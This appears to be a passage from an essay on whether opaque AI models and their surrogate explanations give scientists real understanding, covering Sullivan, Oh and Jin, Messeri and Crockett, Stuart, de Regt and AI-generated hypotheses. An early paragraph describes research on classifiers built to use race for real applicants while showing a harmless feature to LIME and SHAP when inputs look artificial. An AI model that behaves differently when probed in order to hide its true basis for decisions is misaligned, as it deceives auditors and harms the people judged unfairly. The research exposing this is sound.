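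To judge a surrogate, Sullivan first asks what it is for. The next questions are what kind of idealisation suits that purpose, what test would show that it has succeeded, and whether the people who receive the explanation can tell what has been simplified. For a surrogate meant to isolate the difference-makers, as in Strevens's account, Sullivan considers two main tests:

- **Matching:** the surrogate and the opaque model give the same output for every input.
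- **Elimination:** removing the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant does not change the opaque model's decision.

Either test can also have a weaker version, in which the surrogate only has to pass with a high enough probability.

The evidence is not encouraging. In a 2019 comparison, the best method agreed with the opaque model only about 85 per cent of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test directly, but other researchers have built classifiers that hide their most important feature from LIME and SHAP. These methods run a classifier on artificial variants of an input, so it can, for example, use race to decide about real applicants and a harmless feature when an input looks artificial.

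Requiring a surrogate to match the network for every input seems too strict. The ideal gas law would fail the same test, since it is 20 per cent off for carbon dioxide at half a litre per mole. Physicists can still use the law because they know the range in which it is accurate, and a surrogate could come with one too. The line 2x − 1, for example, is within 1 per cent of the network from about 46 to 55 kilometres per hour. A scientist given a list of "important features" without such a range cannot tell how far to trust it.

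Sullivan's question about purpose applies even to explanations that match the opaque model perfectly. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application mainly because of the applicant's gender. A counterfactual explanation limited to things the applicant can change might be that the program would have approved the loan if the applicant had paid off a debt. Paying off the debt could be good advice, but the explanation hides the main reason for the decision. It could also be bad advice if it would use up savings that the program counts in the applicant's favour. To advise well, the bank needs to know how the applicant's debts and savings affect each other, as well as how they affect the program's decision.

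Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. In one study, attacks designed to fool one method, LIME, did not fool another, SHAP. But people would need a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and too many explanations can confuse them. Methods that rely on the same artificial variants of an input may also share mistakes, as climate models do.

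### What accuracy cannot show

Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better surrogates would not be enough to explain the world. They call an opaque model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the model. They argue that neither property shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

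One example is a set of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays from the same sources as their training data. But explanations of their predictions highlighted the lungs as well as the edges of the images and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed that the markers affected the predictions by swapping them between images, which changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

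More testing would not expose every such problem. Suppose that radiographers everywhere position sick patients slightly differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, so no amount of data from routine imaging can distinguish them. Researchers would have to deliberately image sick patients in the position used for healthy ones, for example by imaging everyone on a ward in the same position. They would think of doing this only if they already suspected that position matters.

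Oh and Jin then argue that even a model that is right about every possible input might work differently from the phenomenon. For instance, two programs can square whole numbers in different ways. One multiplies x by itself, and the other adds up the first x odd numbers, so that 3² is 1 + 3 + 5. Their outputs always agree, but someone who knew exactly how one worked would not know how the other did. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can at most suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon. Scientists need theory, experiments or other outside evidence to support it.

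Oh and Jin's argument is good about mechanisms but less convincing about dependence. They count the way an outcome would change under other conditions as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model is right about every input, including inputs that people set by intervening, a faithful explanation of the model shows how the outcome would change. On Woodward's and Potochnik's accounts, that can be enough for understanding, even if the mechanism remains unknown. In practice, though, scientists could learn that a model was this good only by intervening on the world, which is one kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin ask for.

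Scientists can also learn about associations from an opaque model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a researcher studying Portuguese pupils, whose grades range from 0 to 20. A simple linear model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, plus 0.77 for every point above the average. A neural network that also uses the pupils' other characteristics reduces the typical error from about 4 points to 3, but none of its weights can be interpreted in the way the 0.77 can.

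The researcher can recover something similar by averaging the network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade. If the network is accurate, this gives a good estimate of how maths grades vary with Portuguese grades among real pupils. Lowering one pupil's Portuguese grade alone from 15 to 5 might instead create a pupil unlike any in the data, and the result would describe only the network. Neither calculation shows whether better teaching of Portuguese would raise maths grades.

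### Illusions of understanding

Even with a good explanation, scientists may overestimate what they have learned from it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways in which this can happen:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists believe that they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for example because their model predicts it with 97 per cent accuracy.
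- **Exploratory breadth:** scientists believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
- **Objectivity:** scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

The evidence is strongest for the illusion of depth. In one experiment, people who read that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they knew without the internet, and students who answered test questions with an AI's help overestimated their own knowledge. Most of the participants were not scientists. Expertise might protect scientists in their own field, but Messeri and Crockett warn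 that the risk can grow when scientists use AI tools outside that field, because they may not know enough to notice when a result is too good to be true.

Messeri and Crockett support their claim about the illusion of breadth partly with an analogy. When social scientists began to run more studies online, they relied more on questionnaires, which work well online, and less on direct observation of behaviour. AI could similarly favour questions that researchers can answer with large amounts of numerical data. This would narrow research, but scientists would have the illusion only if they did not notice the narrowing. To find out, one could ask them which hypotheses they had set aside because their tools could not test them. Scientists who could give a good list would not have the illusion.

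Researchers could test for the illusion of depth, as suggested earlier for simulations, by giving scientists a surrogate explanation and asking them to predict the opaque model's output for new inputs, then asking what would happen in the world and why. An engineer who had seen only the line 2x − 1 should be confident in a prediction at 55 kilometres per hour and unsure of one at 150. Someone equally confident in both would have the illusion.

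### Skills and benchmarks

Michael Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* that a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully, under a range of conditions, to achieve some goal, and deserve credit for having gained those skills. Most people are born with the ability to see an X-ray, but it takes years of practice to gain the skill of seeing a tumour in it.

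On this account, an AI system has abilities but no understanding, because it is not responsible for anything it does. People can still increase their own understanding by learning to use AI systems well. Stuart also allows that a laboratory can understand as a group. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold, for example, has some pragmatic understanding of how proteins fold, because its members know how to use the program's predictions. But its understanding of how small molecules bind to proteins may be narrower than its members think. In Masters and colleagues' tests, AlphaFold 3 often still placed a molecule in a pocket that could no longer hold it.

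The requirement that people deserve credit seems doubtful. Suppose a scientist woke up with all the skills of an expert radiologist, without having practised. The scientist could find the same tumours, answer the same questions and teach the same students as any expert. The scientist would not deserve credit for this, but it would be odd to say that the other experts understood X-rays and the scientist did not. Stuart could reply that skills always come from practice, but then the requirement describes how people usually come to understand something, not what understanding is.

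Henk de Regt and three colleagues proposed a benchmark in 2024 that does not require credit and applies to people and machines alike. As Stuart reports it, how well someone or something understands a phenomenon depends on how far it

1. has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon;
2. can produce explanations of it that are consistent and agree with the evidence;
3. can correctly answer a wide range of questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

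An engineer who knows only the line for braking distances can answer a few questions of the third kind, and one who knows that braking distance grows with the square of speed can answer more. An engineer who also knows why can work out that a wet road lengthens the distance and that a heavier car with the same grip stops in about the same distance.

Stuart objects that AI systems may not represent anything, and that a test of behaviour cannot show what a system represents, so the first condition is the hardest to apply. An examiner can test the other two by asking questions, if the answers are not in the training data. Dropping the first condition would make the benchmark easier to use, but it would then measure only performance.

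*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) had already applied de Regt's earlier test to AI. The test is whether someone can recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation. The paper points out that scientists would not be satisfied with a machine that only made correct predictions, however useful it was. De Regt is cautious about what a high score on the new benchmark would mean, and said in an interview for Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025) that he was "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding". It may matter more whether a scientist who has used such a system can then pass the same test without its help.

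### When an AI system proposes the mechanism

An AI system can also propose a mechanism in plain words. People can then understand and test the proposal even if they don't know how the system arrived at it, just as they could with a hypothesis that came to a chemist in a dream.

In 2025, for example, microbiologists at Imperial College London tested AI co-scientist, a Google system built from several language-model agents, on a question they had already answered in unpublished laboratory work. The question was why identical pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside protein shells turn up in different species. A shell needs a tail to get its DNA into a bacterium, and a tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria. The researchers had found that the shells can attach to tails from different viruses, which lets the DNA enter different species. They gave the system some background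 and asked it the question, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

The experiments confirmed the hypothesis, but the system had useful clues. The researchers had shown in a 2023 paper that these pieces of DNA take their tails from viruses, so the system only had to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of different species. The case is also weak evidence that AI increases understanding, because the researchers could explain the spread of the DNA before they asked the system. The system's four other suggestions are a better test, and the researchers began to investigate one that they had not thought of.

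Most AI-generated hypotheses have not yet been tested by experiment. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part supplied 25,139 sets of ratings of how new, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to pursue it.

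These scientists knew the puzzles better than almost anyone, so their ratings are a good guide to whether a hypothesis is worth testing. But the ratings don't test the hypotheses, and an expert may underrate an idea because it is unfamiliar. Those who accepted the invitation may also have been unusually interested in AI. If AI systems rarely reject an idea, as the paper's title suggests, people have to reject more ideas themselves.

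### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI systems propose ideas faster than scientists can test them, untested ideas accumulate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow faster even if AI also speeds up testing. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test six of them, so its backlog grows by four a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas and raises the number of tests by half, the laboratory tests nine ideas out of 20, and the backlog grows by 11 a month. The laboratory is still learning more than before, so a growing backlog is not bad in itself, but more depends on which ideas the scientists choose to test.

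Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, think that AI may change research most by affecting which ideas scientists choose to pursue. Scientists usually judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by asking, for example, whether it is plausible, fits the evidence and would explain much. They also consider the cost. When AI makes some projects much cheaper, scientists may drift towards them without deciding that they are the most important.

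Ting and colleagues also doubt that recovering known laws from data helps astronomers much. Astronomers already know the basic laws that govern galaxies and can simulate galaxies well. They want to understand how these laws produce the galaxies they see, and which observations would reveal something new. Ting and colleagues say that experienced researchers find AI much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding good ones. That judgement dates from a workshop in December 2025, and AI systems have improved quickly since then, so it may already be too pessimistic.

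Ting and colleagues' comparison of opaque models with simulations is likely to stay relevant for longer. About 20 years ago, some astronomers dismissed simulations as not real theory. Astronomers now accept them but still check them against observations. Ting and colleagues expect that astronomers could come to accept opaque models in the same way, once they have worked out which questions each kind of model suits and how to check its answers.

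Using AI to check ideas as well as propose them would reduce the backlog. But *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that, until people can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable, the checks must not depend entirely on those systems. It therefore recommends that scientists remain able to explain an AI system's claims, assumptions and methods, and to reject its claims when necessary.

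If the system that proposes a hypothesis and the system that reviews it were trained on the same papers, both may make the same error. Climate models that share a mistake pose the same danger. An experiment on bacteria does not depend on those papers in the same way, although someone still has to choose the right experiment and understand the result.
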